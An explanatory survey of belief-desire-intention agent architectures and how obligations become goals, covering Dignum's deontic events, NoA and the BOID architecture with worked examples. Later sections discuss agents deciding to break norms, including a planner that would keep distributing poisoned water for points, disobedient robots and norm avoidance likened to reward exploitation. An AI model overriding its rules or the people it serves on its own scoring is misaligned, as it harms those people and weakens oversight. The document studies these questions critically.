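# Obligations as Goals in Agent Architectures: BOID and Norm-Aware BDI Agents

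## What are the parts of a belief-desire-intention agent, and what is a norm to it?

In computer science, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system is a group of such programs sharing an environment. A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions. Since about 2000, researchers on normative multi-agent systems have added norms, which are explicit rules about what an agent must, must not or may do. In some of their designs, an obligation is a source of goals, but the agent's desires or earlier commitments can override it.

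The BDI model is older than the architectures that add obligations to it, and it has been used in working software. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) covered both its theory and its engineering. Its main example was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and a few more for jobs such as sequencing the landings and modelling the wind. *BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) surveyed three decades of such work, and *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) is part of the continuing development of programming languages for BDI agents. The survey leaves out architectures that add obligations because they go beyond the original concept. Those architectures have also been used much less in practice, and most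 of the evidence about them consists of proofs and small demonstrations.

### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

Suppose an agent has promised to review a paper for a conference by five o'clock on Friday. This example is slightly adapted from *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012).

The agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which can be wrong. It might believe that today is Wednesday, that the paper is in its inbox, and that a review takes four hours. It needs to store these beliefs because it cannot sense the whole environment at once. Its desires are the states it would like to see, such as a finished paper of its own or a free Thursday evening. A goal is a state the agent has chosen to pursue, and an intention is a goal or plan it has already committed to and carries into later decisions.

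The agent also has a plan library of ready-made recipes. In Rao and Georgeff's version, each recipe has a trigger (the event that calls for it), a precondition (what must hold before the agent can execute it) and a body of actions and subgoals. For example, a recipe might have the trigger "a review is due", the precondition "I have the full text" and the body "read, write the assessment, submit". Having a recipe in the library does not commit the agent to using it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, distinguish these recipes from what the agent has adopted, and reserve the word "plan" for the latter.

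The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that intentions add to beliefs and desires by coordinating conduct over time, and so have to fit together, as desires do not. Someone can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that only one is possible, but cannot sensibly intend to do both. With Israel and Pollack, he added that an agent with limited time to compute cannot keep reweighing everything, and that its existing intentions reduce this work by giving it a definite problem to solve and ruling out options that conflict with them.

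The designer chooses how firmly an agent holds its intentions. Under classical decision theory, the agent would choose again whenever something changed, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of commitment between or near these extremes. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change in the relevant way, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change. The OASIS sequencer was single-minded. It kept to a landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its slot, and a shift in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. A single-minded reviewer would carry on after it had stopped wanting to review, but would stop if it learned that the authors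 had withdrawn the paper.

### The interpreter loop

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle. The version below is Rao and Georgeff's, with the explicit first step from *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000).

1. **Pick an event.** A queue holds whatever awaits a response: a message from the programme chair, a change of belief, a subgoal that a running plan has produced. The Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first implemented BDI systems, takes one event at a time.
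2. **List the plans that fit.** The agent collects every recipe whose trigger matches the event and whose precondition it believes true. For the review these might be "write it myself" and "ask a colleague to write it".
3. **Deliberate.** The agent selects among the listed plans, using either a fixed strategy or further plans about how to choose plans.
4. **Update the intentions.** A plan that answers an outside event starts a new intention. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention it serves, so that each intention becomes a stack.
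5. **Act.** The agent carries out the next step of an intention, say opening the file, and then adds any new outside events to the queue.
6. **Drop what is finished or hopeless.** Desires that have come true and intentions that the agent has satisfied leave the store, and so do those it can no longer achieve.

An ordinary goal ends at the sixth step. Once the agent believes the review is in, it has no reason to keep working on it.

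Rao and Georgeff call this loop an idealisation. In its pure form, the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no procedure can compute. Working systems keep the loop but restrict beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if", and restrict options to plans the programmer has written. Such an agent therefore cannot carry out a duty if its library has no plan for it, however heavily it weighs that duty in deliberation. The six steps also do not distinguish a state the agent wants from one it owes to somebody else.

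### From desires to goals

Representing that difference requires separating desires from goals, but many writers on BDI agents use the two words almost interchangeably. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) complain that formal models usually contain only desires or only goals, with little account of how desires become goals.

Their distinction turns on feasibility and consistency. Desires arise inside the agent, and they may be impossible to satisfy or may contradict one another. Goals are the outcome of a decision, and the agent should be able to achieve them, both singly and together. In logical notation, with G(φ) for "the agent has φ as a goal", goals obey the axiom

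G(φ) → ¬G(¬φ)

so that an agent with the goal φ does not also have the goal not-φ. Desires obey no such axiom. (Practice is looser than theory here. De Silva and colleagues point out that many agent languages let an agent hold several goals that it cannot achieve at the same time, so that these "goals" work more like desires.)

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg also observe that people can desire something without intending it, or intend something without desiring it. A person may desire to insult the boss but never intend to, or intend to spend the weekend finishing a paper while wishing not to work at all. If agents do not usually intend things for no reason, the second case implies that some of their goals must have a source other than desire. In their account, obligations are one such source.

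An agent with several sources of motivation needs a way to get from a heap of conflicting motives to a consistent set of goals. One tool for this comes from a different part of artificial intelligence. Default logic, which Reiter (1979) introduced in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, deals with rules of thumb that hold unless something speaks against them. A default rule has the form

φ : ψ / χ

and means: if φ is known, and ψ is consistent with what is known, conclude χ. Later information may force the reasoner to take the conclusion back.

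*A Tutorial on Default Logics* (Antoniou, 1999) gives an example with two rules: Greens normally do not like cars, and members of the automobile association normally do. If someone is both and the reasoner applies the first rule, it concludes that this person does not like cars. The second rule is then blocked, because its conclusion would contradict what the reasoner already holds. Starting with the second rule blocks the first in the same way. Each order produces an extension, which is a consistent set of statements to which no further rule applies. This example has two extensions, and nothing in the rules favours either. Other sets of rules have exactly one extension, and some have none, as can happen when a rule's conclusion contradicts its own assumption.

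The reviewing agent can be in the same position. Suppose one rule leads from "I promised a review" to "the review is done on Thursday evening", and another from "I have a free evening" to "my own paper is done on Thursday evening". If the agent has time for only one, the rules have two extensions. If we read the conclusions as states to bring about, each extension becomes a candidate set of goals. BOID, an architecture from 2001, handles obligations in roughly this way, alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Something other than the rules then has to determine which extension the agent acts on.

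### What a norm contains

"Reviewers must return their reviews on time" is too vague for a program. Alechina, Dastani and Logan write a conditional obligation as

⟨c, O(i, o), d, s⟩

If condition c holds, agent i must make o true before deadline d or incur sanction s. In the conference example, c is that the conference is collecting reviews and the chair has assigned paper p to reviewer r. Agent i is r, and o is that r has returned the review of p. The deadline d is the start of the notification phase, when authors learn the result, and the sanction s is being blacklisted.

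As long as the chair has assigned no papers, this norm asks nothing of anyone. When the chair assigns one, the condition comes true and the general norm yields a detached obligation, a concrete duty for one reviewer and one paper. In the authors' design the conference organisation sends it to the agent as an event:

obligation(r, review of p returned, notification, blacklist)

The duty no longer includes the condition, because the condition has been met. The deadline becomes a specific time, in this case 5pm on Friday. The agent receives the duty as an event, so the duty can enter the ordinary BDI loop at the first step.

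In a later paper, *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), Alechina, Dastani and Logan define how a detached obligation ends. The agent obeys it if the required state comes about before the deadline, and violates it if the deadline comes first. Either event ends the obligation, unless the same norm applies again at once. The obligation does not end just because the condition that triggered it stops holding. Read literally, this means that if the chair gives a reviewer's paper to somebody else on Wednesday, the original reviewer still owes the review on Friday, unless the designer writes the reassignment into the norm.

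Authors distinguish norms from obligations in different ways. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg use "norm" for the standing customs of a group and "obligation" for what an agent owes to a particular party, typically because it made a promise or signed a contract. The penalty for a violation may range from a brief loss of reputation to expulsion. In the broader usage now common, a norm is any such explicit rule, and an obligation is a norm, or an instance of one, that requires the agent to bring something about.

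Alechina, Dastani and Logan call an agent norm-aware if it can deliberate about its goals, the norms and the sanctions before selecting a plan. Such an agent may break a norm and accept the sanction, for instance when a family emergency leaves no time for the review. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) traces this idea through a long line of designs in which agents represent norms explicitly and decide whether to comply.

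### Duties to act and duties to refrain

A prohibition has the same parts as an obligation, with "must not" in place of "must". Under the 2013 definitions, an agent violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before the required state occurs, and violates a prohibition if the forbidden state occurs before the deadline. In the 2012 paper, an agent receives one sanction for missing an obligation, but a sanction for every breach of a prohibition. For example, an author who keeps submitting papers over an eight-page limit has each of them rejected.

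Obligations and prohibitions are formally symmetric but differ greatly in practice. An agent that does nothing will normally comply with its prohibitions but miss the deadline for every obligation. Tina Balke and colleagues discuss what this means for enforcement in the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues. A railway can prevent people from travelling without a ticket by installing gates that open only for a valid ticket, but a gate cannot make a passenger perform an action. To guarantee that an autonomous agent fulfils an obligation, one would have to force it to act, which Balke and colleagues think is impossible except perhaps in extreme cases. The remaining option is to attach consequences to the act or its omission and let the agent decide.

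The argument is about agents whose decisions an outsider does not control. A designer who writes the reviewing agent's code could hard-wire the review, but the agent would then write it even during the family emergency. A filter has the opposite fault, because it removes forbidden options but cannot propose new ones, so it cannot add writing the review to the agent's options.

The designer therefore has to make a machine do what it ought to do, as well as avoid what it ought not to do, without letting the duty override everything else. The duty must be strong enough to add "write the review" to the agent's goals on Wednesday, when the agent has no other reason to write it. It must also give way to the emergency on Thursday, and require nothing more once the review is submitted.

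## Why treat an obligation as a motive and not as a filter?

A designer who tried to handle the promised review with a filter would naturally place it between two steps of the interpreter loop, listing the plans that fit an event and choosing among them. Since a filter only removes options, if X is the list and f(X) is what comes through, then

f(X) ⊆ X

and so f(∅) = ∅. On Wednesday, nothing has happened that would lead the agent to list "write the review". If its list is empty, it stays empty. If the list contains "carry on with my own paper", the most the filter can do is remove that as well, and the agent then sits idle until the deadline passes.

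A filter could enforce a duty to write the review by banning everything else, but only in a program that considers every available action at every moment, as a simple chess program considers every legal move. A BDI agent lists only the plans that answer some event, which is much of what makes it fast enough to use, so something must first create an event that the plan to write the review answers.

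In *NoA*, Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) described an architecture in which obligations motivate the agent to act and prohibitions restrict it. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) assigned them the same roles in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*. Alechina, Dastani and Logan built a similar split into their agent language, N-2APL.

### Obeying as a decision

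A separate argument against filters concerns the agent's freedom to refuse. In 2000, Dignum and colleagues argued that a designer should not use norms merely to screen an agent's candidate goals, because the agent would then obey every norm it could. They wanted the agent to decide, for reasons, whether to obey. This objection would apply even to a device that could add options. An agent that automatically turned every duty into a goal, and always put that goal first, would start the review on Wednesday and keep writing through the family emergency on Thursday.

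Dignum and colleagues use the example of an office where everyone starts work at nine to show how a norm can be a reason to act. If people arrive then only because they have just taken their children to school, the starting time just describes what they do. Once the office treats nine o'clock as its standard, the standard itself is a reason to arrive at nine, even in the school holidays. If the office also docks an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times, the standard becomes what Dignum and colleagues call an obligation, because violating it carries a penalty.

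Dignum and colleagues think that employees' decisions to comply usually depend on more than whether the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the burden of complying. Their reason is that a decent society also has a norm that people keep their obligations. A person who rejects that norm may still arrive on time for fear of the penalty, but someone who accepts it has a reason to arrive on time even when nobody is checking.

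They also had two practical reasons for storing norms as explicit data instead of hardwiring them. Circumstances can make a norm obsolete, and an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. These are good reasons to let an agent look up the current norms, but it could do that and still obey them all. The case for letting it disobey comes mainly from conflicts between duties.

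Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberate Normative Agents*, had already modelled reasoning about norms in DESIRE, a framework for designing agents. Dignum, Morley, Sonenberg and Cavedon instead extended the standard BDI loop, and concentrated on how a norm gives rise to a candidate intention. They write a conditional obligation as

O<sub>a,b</sub>(p | q)

which means that agent a owes it to agent b to bring about p when q is true. (A further index, omitted here, names the organisation that enforces the penalty.) When q comes true, a new event, O<sub>a,b</sub>(p), joins the agent's queue. They call this a deontic event, "deontic" meaning "concerned with duty". The agent's library contains plans with such events as their triggers, and the loop handles them like any others.

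The most obvious response to the event is a plan to achieve p, but a programmer can also write other plans. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country. The event makes the agent consider the obligation, but the agent must still choose how to respond.

They list several reasons why an agent might not follow a norm whose condition has come true:

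- The agent has never adopted the norm.
- The norm conflicts with another norm or obligation. For instance, a department may expect its staff at the weekly seminar when one of them owes somebody a telephone call at that hour.
- The norm conflicts with something the agent already intends to do.
- The agent works out that following the norm in this case would defeat the norm's own purpose.

Their paper deals only with the two kinds of conflict and leaves the other reasons aside.

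### Al, Bob and Chris

Their main example is Al, an information-gathering agent that has agreed to do one job for Bob, its boss, and another for Chris, a co-worker. Both jobs are due at the same time, and Al can do only one. If there is nothing else to consider, Al can serve Bob, serve Chris or do nothing. Duties to a boss rank above duties to a co-worker, so Al serves Bob.

Dignum and colleagues then add a norm that an agent should tell someone if it owes them a job and does not intend to do it. Because this norm depends on Al's own intentions, it does not apply until Al has decided against doing the job. In the ordinary loop, Al could make that decision in one cycle and discover only in the next that it has to tell Bob. Suppose the job is trivial, Al has no way of reaching Bob, and defaulting without warning would make Al look unreliable. Al would then have to accept the damage to its reputation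 or try to undo a commitment it had just made. If it had looked ahead, it would have had a strong reason to do the job.

The solution is to let the agent consider duties that do not exist yet. Before it lists its options, the agent works out which further deontic events its possible choices would create. It repeats this step for any events that those would create in turn, and adds the results to the events it is handling. Each option is then a set of plans for the agent to carry out together.

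Al has eight such options. It can serve Bob and either tell Chris or not, serve Chris and either tell Bob or not, or serve neither and tell both, only Bob, only Chris or nobody. With no other influences, a socially responsible agent would serve Bob and warn Chris.

The ranking sometimes leaves the choice open. The organisation may also have a norm against overburdening colleagues under severe stress, and Chris may be one. If nothing ranks that norm against Al's duty to its boss, Al can reasonably serve Chris and warn Bob instead. Two agents with different preferences could choose differently without either being irresponsible.

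Looking ahead also makes deliberation take more computation. For n jobs of which Al can do only one, the same way of counting gives (n + 2) · 2<sup>n−1</sup> options, or 8 for two jobs and 6,144 for ten. Al could shorten the list by handling one event at a time, but would again risk committing too early. Dignum and colleagues present the modified loop through this worked example, without an experiment, and acknowledge that they have no complete method for resolving conflicts.

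### Three sellers and fifty dollars

In a later paper, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg construct a harder case, in which each kind of motive favours a different choice. A user asks a software agent to buy a book as cheaply as possible. The agent bids $35 in an eBay auction. It also asks a broker, El Cheapo, to look for a copy, and commits to buying it if the broker finds one for less than $30. The user then says that the book must arrive by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon for $40. Just then the eBay bid wins, and moments later El Cheapo reports a copy at $28.

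The agent now owes $103 for three copies of a book, and the user can spend at most $50. Even the two cheapest copies would cost $63, so the agent can pay only one seller.

| Seller | Price | Consequence of not paying | Total cost of choosing this seller | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | $10 cancellation fee | $40 | Penalties |
| eBay | $35 | Damage to public reputation | $45 | Norms |
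| El Cheapo | $28 | Some hassle; reputation suffers only with the broker | $38 | Desires |

The penalties favour Amazon, the only seller that charges for a default. The norms require the agent to keep all its commitments if it can, and otherwise to put public ones first, which favours eBay. The desire to spend little favours El Cheapo, which is still the cheapest by $2 after the agent has paid Amazon's fee. A filter that removed every option that broke a commitment would be useless here, because it would leave only the option of paying all three sellers, which the budget rules out.

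Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg point out that a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how the three rankings can be combined. Arrow's theorem concerns the preferences of different people, but a similar result applies to the different motives of a single agent. It shows that no general method can have all of a short list of attractive properties. These include respecting every preference that conflicts with no other motive, comparing any two options that can be compared under at least one motive, and not letting the same motive always determine the result.

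One solution is to give up the last of these properties and rank the motives in a fixed order, as designers can do in BOID. Another is to put all the motives on one numerical scale, so that a strong desire can outweigh a small penalty. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg object that the weights would then be the same in every situation. They think that $10 should matter less to someone with a higher income, and that an obligation should matter more when the agent knows and trusts the other party. Their objection applies more to fixed weights than to numbers, since a utility function could take income and trust as inputs, though somebody would have to specify it.

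One proposed rule of thumb is to choose the option supported by at least two of the three motives (desires, obligations and norms). If obligations and norms both conflict with a desire, the agent should comply with them, because sanctions from others could interfere with its later goals. If desires and obligations both conflict with a norm, the agent should follow the obligation, because it chose to take it on. When there are only two options and each motive supports one of them, the rule always gives an answer, because at least two motives must support the same option. The book buyer has three options, each supported by a different motive, so the rule gives no answer.

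The agent then has to work out the consequences of each choice. If the user does not expect to deal with eBay or El Cheapo again, paying Amazon may be best. If the agent often buys on eBay and can avoid Amazon's fee, eBay may be better. In the story, the agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee and offers to pay eBay. It then discovers that the seller misdescribed the goods, cancels the bid and buys from El Cheapo, and so satisfies all its obligations, norms and desires.

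The agent escapes the conflict through negotiation and luck. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg say that an agent should compare the "scores" of the possible outcomes, but they give no general method for calculating them.

### A duty that the agent cannot refuse

In these two papers, an obligation gives the agent something to do, and the agent may decide not to do it. A designer can adopt the first feature without the second, as Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck did in 2009 in a design for agents whose norms do not conflict. According to Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Meneguzzi and Luck's design adds goals for obligations and suppresses plans for prohibitions, but the agent cannot decide to violate a norm. A reviewing agent of this kind would start the review once the duty arose, which no filter could make it do. It would also keep reviewing through the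 emergency unless somebody had written an exception into the norm.

Meneguzzi and Luck later changed the second choice. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, which they wrote with Rodrigues and others, proposes a framework that, according to Winikoff and colleagues, allows an agent to decide which norms to violate if it knows the utilities involved. JaCaMo, a programming platform for multi-agent systems, leaves the choice to the programmer. It sends the agent an event when a new obligation arises, much as Dignum and colleagues had proposed, but has no mechanism for reasoning about the norm.

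NoA can look like another architecture whose agents always comply, because its agents check their plans against the norms in their contracts. But Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, state that NoA agents do not filter out options that would break a norm, and can decide to act against their norms. The architecture gives them information about the options instead. A plan counts as consistent with the norms if it meets three conditions:

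- The plan is not itself a forbidden action.
- None of its effects is a forbidden state.
- None of its effects undoes a state that the agent has an obligation to achieve.

An obligation is strongly consistent if every plan that would fulfil it passes this test, weakly consistent if at least one does, and inconsistent if none does.

In an example from work on NoA, a research institute has promised to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids disclosing the data, and its budget does not cover a commercial analysis service. A free service is available, but it requires users to make their data public. Both ways of doing the analysis break a term of the contract, so the obligation is inconsistent. A filter would leave the institute's agent with no plan. A NoA agent can identify the conflicting terms and ask the company to lift the confidentiality clause or raise the budget.

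Shams and colleagues nevertheless class Kollingbaum's 2005 work with approaches in which agents usually try to comply. This is compatible with NoA allowing an agent to violate a norm, because the techniques in *Norm Refinement* are mostly ways of finding or negotiating an option that complies with the norm.

### Is a machine that can break rules defective?

Researchers have defended agents that can break rules because norms conflict and no set of rules can foresee every case. This is their reply to an engineer who may object that a machine seems faulty if it can break a correct rule, and that somebody should fix a rule that is wrong.

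An agent with conflicting duties will break one of them whatever it does. The book buyer cannot pay all three sellers, and the research institute cannot honour its contract with either of the available services. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that designers cannot guarantee, even in simple scenarios, that an agent will avoid such conflicts. An agent that can only obey cannot proceed when such a conflict occurs.

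This reply supports the ability to choose between norms, but it does not justify breaking a norm to satisfy a desire. A designer could accept it and still build an agent that always follows the highest-ranking applicable norm. The agent also causes some conflicts itself. The book buyer owes money to three sellers because it made commitments in three places at once, and it could have avoided the problem by shopping more cautiously.

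Shams and colleagues go further and argue that an agent may be better off violating a norm that stands in the way of an important goal. Their planner scores a plan by adding the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it breaks. In their earthquake-response example, running a hospital is worth 25 points and requires a supply of water. Failing to stop water distribution after poison is detected carries a penalty of 10. If the planner could get the hospital running only by breaking the water norm, it would gain 15 points and choose to keep distributing poisoned water. The figures are only illustrative, but an agent that weighs norms this way depends heavily on well-chosen weights.

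The argument from unforeseen cases applies even when no two written norms conflict. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that designers can list constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the crossing light is green, but the robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. In a similar example from Dignum and colleagues, an agent might easily violate a norm against deleting files if it knew that a file contained a virus. The engineer could say that both norms just lack an exception, but the guide dog has to act before anyone can add one.

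Even if rules are always incomplete, an agent may still break them in the wrong cases. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four types of disobedience and would waive the sanction for only one, the justified exception. A driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency qualifies. A taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time does not, although it needs the same ability to exceed the limit. A house robot that goes off to recharge when its owner asks for a third beer doesn't qualify either. The other types are civil disobedience, which breaks a rule publicly in order to change it, and trolling, where the agent wants people to see the violation and wants to be sanctioned for it.

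Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an institution tell these cases apart by checking the agent's stated reasons against the evidence before deciding whether to waive the sanction. They analyzed the design conceptually instead of building a small implementation, which they thought would teach them no more about its weaknesses. They acknowledge that they implicitly assume the institution is infallible, so it remains unknown how well a real one could distinguish a sound justification from one that only sounds good.

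An agent may also get around a norm without breaking it, by arranging for the norm not to apply. The institution then has no violation to assess. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* examines this problem, called norm avoidance, in agents that learn by trial and error, and compares it to an agent exploiting flaws in its reward.

The case for treating obligations as filters is strongest where the environment is controlled, the rules are simple and a mistaken violation would do serious harm. Designers can then build the norms in as hard constraints, an approach called regimentation. Shams and colleagues note that this guarantees compliance but greatly reduces the agent's autonomy. Slavkovik and colleagues warn against extending it to digital environments that people share with software, because making violations impossible there can infringe people's basic rights. Even with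 regimentation, a perfectly obedient reviewing agent still needs a motive to start the review.

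## How does BOID turn obligations into goals?

BOID is an agent architecture named after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed it for an agent whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to pursue, given its beliefs and existing intentions. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) contrast this agent, which must first work out its goals, with the Procedural Reasoning System, which starts with its goals and selects among them.

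The method comes from a logic of beliefs and desires that Richmond Thomason published in 2000 and set out again in a later working version, *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2010). Thomason writes both attitudes as default rules, the rules of thumb from Reiter's logic. In one example, a hiker believes that it will rain and that rain will make her wet, but she wants to stay dry even if it rains. If the rule for her desire were applied first, she would conclude that she will stay dry, which is wishful thinking. Thomason therefore gives beliefs precedence over desires. When desires conflict, the rules can have several extensions, and each is an alternative the agent could choose. BOID keeps this scheme and adds rules for obligations and for prior intentions, which are commitments from earlier decisions.

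### Rules, priorities and the loop

Each component holds rules of the form "if a, then b", and the meaning of a rule depends on its component. For the reviewing agent, the rules might look like this:

| Component | Meaning of "if a, then b" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Given a, the agent expects b | If I write the review on Thursday evening, I will not finish my own paper then |
| Obligation | Given a, the agent ought to have b as a goal | If I have promised a review, I write it on Thursday evening |
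| Intention | Given a, the agent has already committed to b | If it is Friday, I travel to the conference |
| Desire | Given a, the agent would like b | If I have a free evening, I finish my own paper |

The condition a can be an observed fact or a goal the agent has already adopted. A rule with no condition is treated as if its condition were always met.

A rule is applicable to a set of statements E if it passes three tests:

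- a is in E.
- ¬b is not in E, so that b would not contradict anything there.
- b is not in E already.

The 2001 definition lacks the third test. Without it, the top-priority rule would still be applicable after the agent used it, and the procedure would choose the same rule forever. Dastani and van der Torre include the test in their 2002 version.

A priority function, written ρ, assigns a number to every rule. The agent then calculates its goals as follows:

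1. **Start with the observations.** These are facts that no rule can override.
2. **Find the applicable rules** in all four components.
3. **Apply the one with the highest priority.** The agent adds its conclusion to the set, along with everything that follows logically.
4. **Return the enlarged set to the belief component.** The agent draws out the expected consequences of what it has just adopted before it considers another motive.
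5. **Stop when no rule is applicable.** The set has then reached a fixed point, and it is an extension.

In symbols, if a → b is the top-priority rule applicable to E<sub>i</sub>, then

E<sub>i+1</sub> = Th(E<sub>i</sub> ∪ {b})

where Th(S) stands for all the logical consequences of S. An agent short of time can stop early and use what it has.

The 2001 and 2002 papers number priorities in opposite directions. The agent applies the rule with the lowest number first in 2001 and the rule with the highest number first in 2002.

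The conclusion of an obligation rule enters the set in the same way as the conclusion of a desire rule, and whichever enters first can block the other. An agent is "social" if all its obligation rules rank above all its desire rules, and "selfish" if the reverse is true. Broersen and colleagues write such an order as four letters, so a BIOD agent applies beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. Designers can also set priorities rule by rule. Dastani and van der Torre mention an agent that ranks some obligations above some desires, and other desires above other obligations.

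### The conference example

Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre gave a fuller account in *Goal Generation in the BOID Architecture* (2002). Their example has five rules, and the highest number goes first:

| Priority | Component | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Belief | If my room is cheap, it is not near the conference |
| 4 | Belief | If my room is near the conference, it is not cheap |
| 3 | Intention | I go to the conference |
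| 2 | Obligation | If I go to the conference, my room is cheap |
| 1 | Desire | If I go to the conference, my room is near it |

The agent starts with an empty set. Neither belief rule is applicable, because the agent has no room yet, so the intention goes first and adds the trip. This makes both the obligation and the desire applicable. The obligation has the higher number, so the agent adds the cheap room. Back in the belief component, the first rule adds that the room is not near the conference. The desire now contradicts the set, and the procedure stops with

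{go, cheap, not near}

This is the social result. If the obligation and the desire swap priority numbers, the agent first adds that the room is near. The second belief rule then adds that it is not cheap, so the agent does not adopt the obligation as a goal. The selfish result is {go, near, not cheap}.

If the obligation and the desire have the same number, the procedure makes two copies of the set, applies the obligation in one and the desire in the other, and continues with each separately. It ends with both of the sets above as candidates, and the agent needs some further way to choose between them.

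BOID completes every candidate set before the agent chooses one. Broersen and colleagues defend this with the example of Al, whose duty to warn Bob depends on Al's own choice. The candidate set that contains Chris's job also includes "not Bob's job" and, as a result, "tell Bob". Many methods for resolving conflicts use only the smallest set of clashing statements, here the jobs for Bob and Chris, and would leave out that duty.

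BOID applies every obligation that nothing blocks. When the two jobs are tied and a duty to warn applies in each case, it therefore produces only two candidate sets, compared with the eight options that Dignum and colleagues gave Al. This saves a good deal of computation, but it also means that a BOID agent does not consider neglecting a duty unless something else in the set conflicts with it.

### Rules that do not work in reverse

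The conference example needs both of its belief rules, although they express the same incompatibility. If the modeller leaves out the second one, "if near, then not cheap", the selfish agent still adds the trip and the nearby room. But nothing in the set contradicts a cheap room, so the obligation applies too, and the agent adopts the goal of a room that is both cheap and near. The remaining belief rule can't prevent this because its condition is met only after the obligation has added the cheap room.

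The 2001 paper seems to contain this mistake in its own main example. An agent intends to go to a conference and must not spend too much on it. It can stay within budget by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel, or an expensive flight with a budget hotel. It wants the better hotel, but knows that the secretary has booked an expensive flight. The rules are:

- **Belief:** The flight is expensive.
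- **Belief:** If I do not overspend, I have a cheap flight and a better hotel.
- **Belief:** If I do not overspend, I have an expensive flight and a budget hotel.
- **Intention:** I go to the conference.
- **Obligation:** If I go to the conference, I do not overspend.
- **Desire:** I stay in a better hotel.

(The printed version appears to have the hotels in the second and third rules the wrong way round, judging by the description in words and the published social result. The run below comes out the same either way.)

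For a social agent of type BIOD, the rules work as intended. The agent adds the expensive flight, the trip and the duty not to overspend. The second belief rule contradicts the flight, so the third applies and adds the budget hotel. The budget hotel then blocks the desire.

The selfish type BIDO tries the desire before the obligation:

| Step | Component | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief | The flight is expensive |
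| 2 | Intention | I go to the conference |
| 3 | Desire | I stay in a better hotel |
| 4 | Obligation | I do not overspend |
| 5 | Belief | Nothing: one budget rule contradicts the flight, the other the hotel |

Broersen and colleagues give a result with only the first three items. By their definition, however, the obligation is applicable at the fourth step, because its condition, going to the conference, is in the set and "I overspend" is not. The agent therefore also adopts the goal of not overspending, even though its flight and hotel together exceed the budget.

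The budget rules lead from "I do not overspend" to a flight and a hotel, and no rule leads back. Ordinary logic allows contraposition, which derives "if not B, then not A" from "if A, then B", but BOID's rules do not. The modeller can repair the example by adding a belief rule that if the flight is expensive and the hotel is a better one, I overspend. This rule applies straight after the desire and blocks the obligation, while the social agent's result stays the same.

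Letting agents apply every rule in reverse would not be a good repair. An agent could then use the second belief rule to conclude from the expensive flight alone that it was overspending. Even the social agent would drop its duty without considering the budget hotel.

*How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)* (Broersen, 2020), a talk given almost two decades after the first paper, presents a similar case. An agent intends to go to a party. If it goes, it wants to drive and ought to drink with its friends. It also intends not to drink if it drives. Intentions rank above obligations, and obligations above desires. The agent first adds going to the party. The intention not to drink doesn't apply yet, because the agent has not decided to drive, so it adds the obligation to drink next. It then adds the desire to drive, which conflicts with nothing added so far. The intention not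 to drink now applies, but the agent has already added drinking, so it ends up drinking and driving.

Broersen describes BOID as greedy because it always applies the best rule currently available. A high-priority rule can therefore lose to a lower-priority one if its condition becomes true too late. Broersen suggests that this happens because BOID lacks contraposition, but questions whether BOID is wrong here. Default rules hold only normally, and contraposing them is often a mistake. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives an abstract example of the same pattern, in which an agent believes p, desires q, and believes that q would bring about not-p. The paper treats both {p} and {p, q} as intuitively acceptable. This leniency suits a rule of thumb better than a fixed budget or a rule against drunk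 driving, so the modeller has to know which rules allow exceptions.

### What beliefs and obligations can rule out

Beliefs come first in every order that the 2001 paper considers in detail. If an agent ought to visit its mother-in-law this week but believes that it has no time, the visit does not become a goal. As with Thomason's hiker, the reason is that an agent should not pursue what it believes to be impossible.

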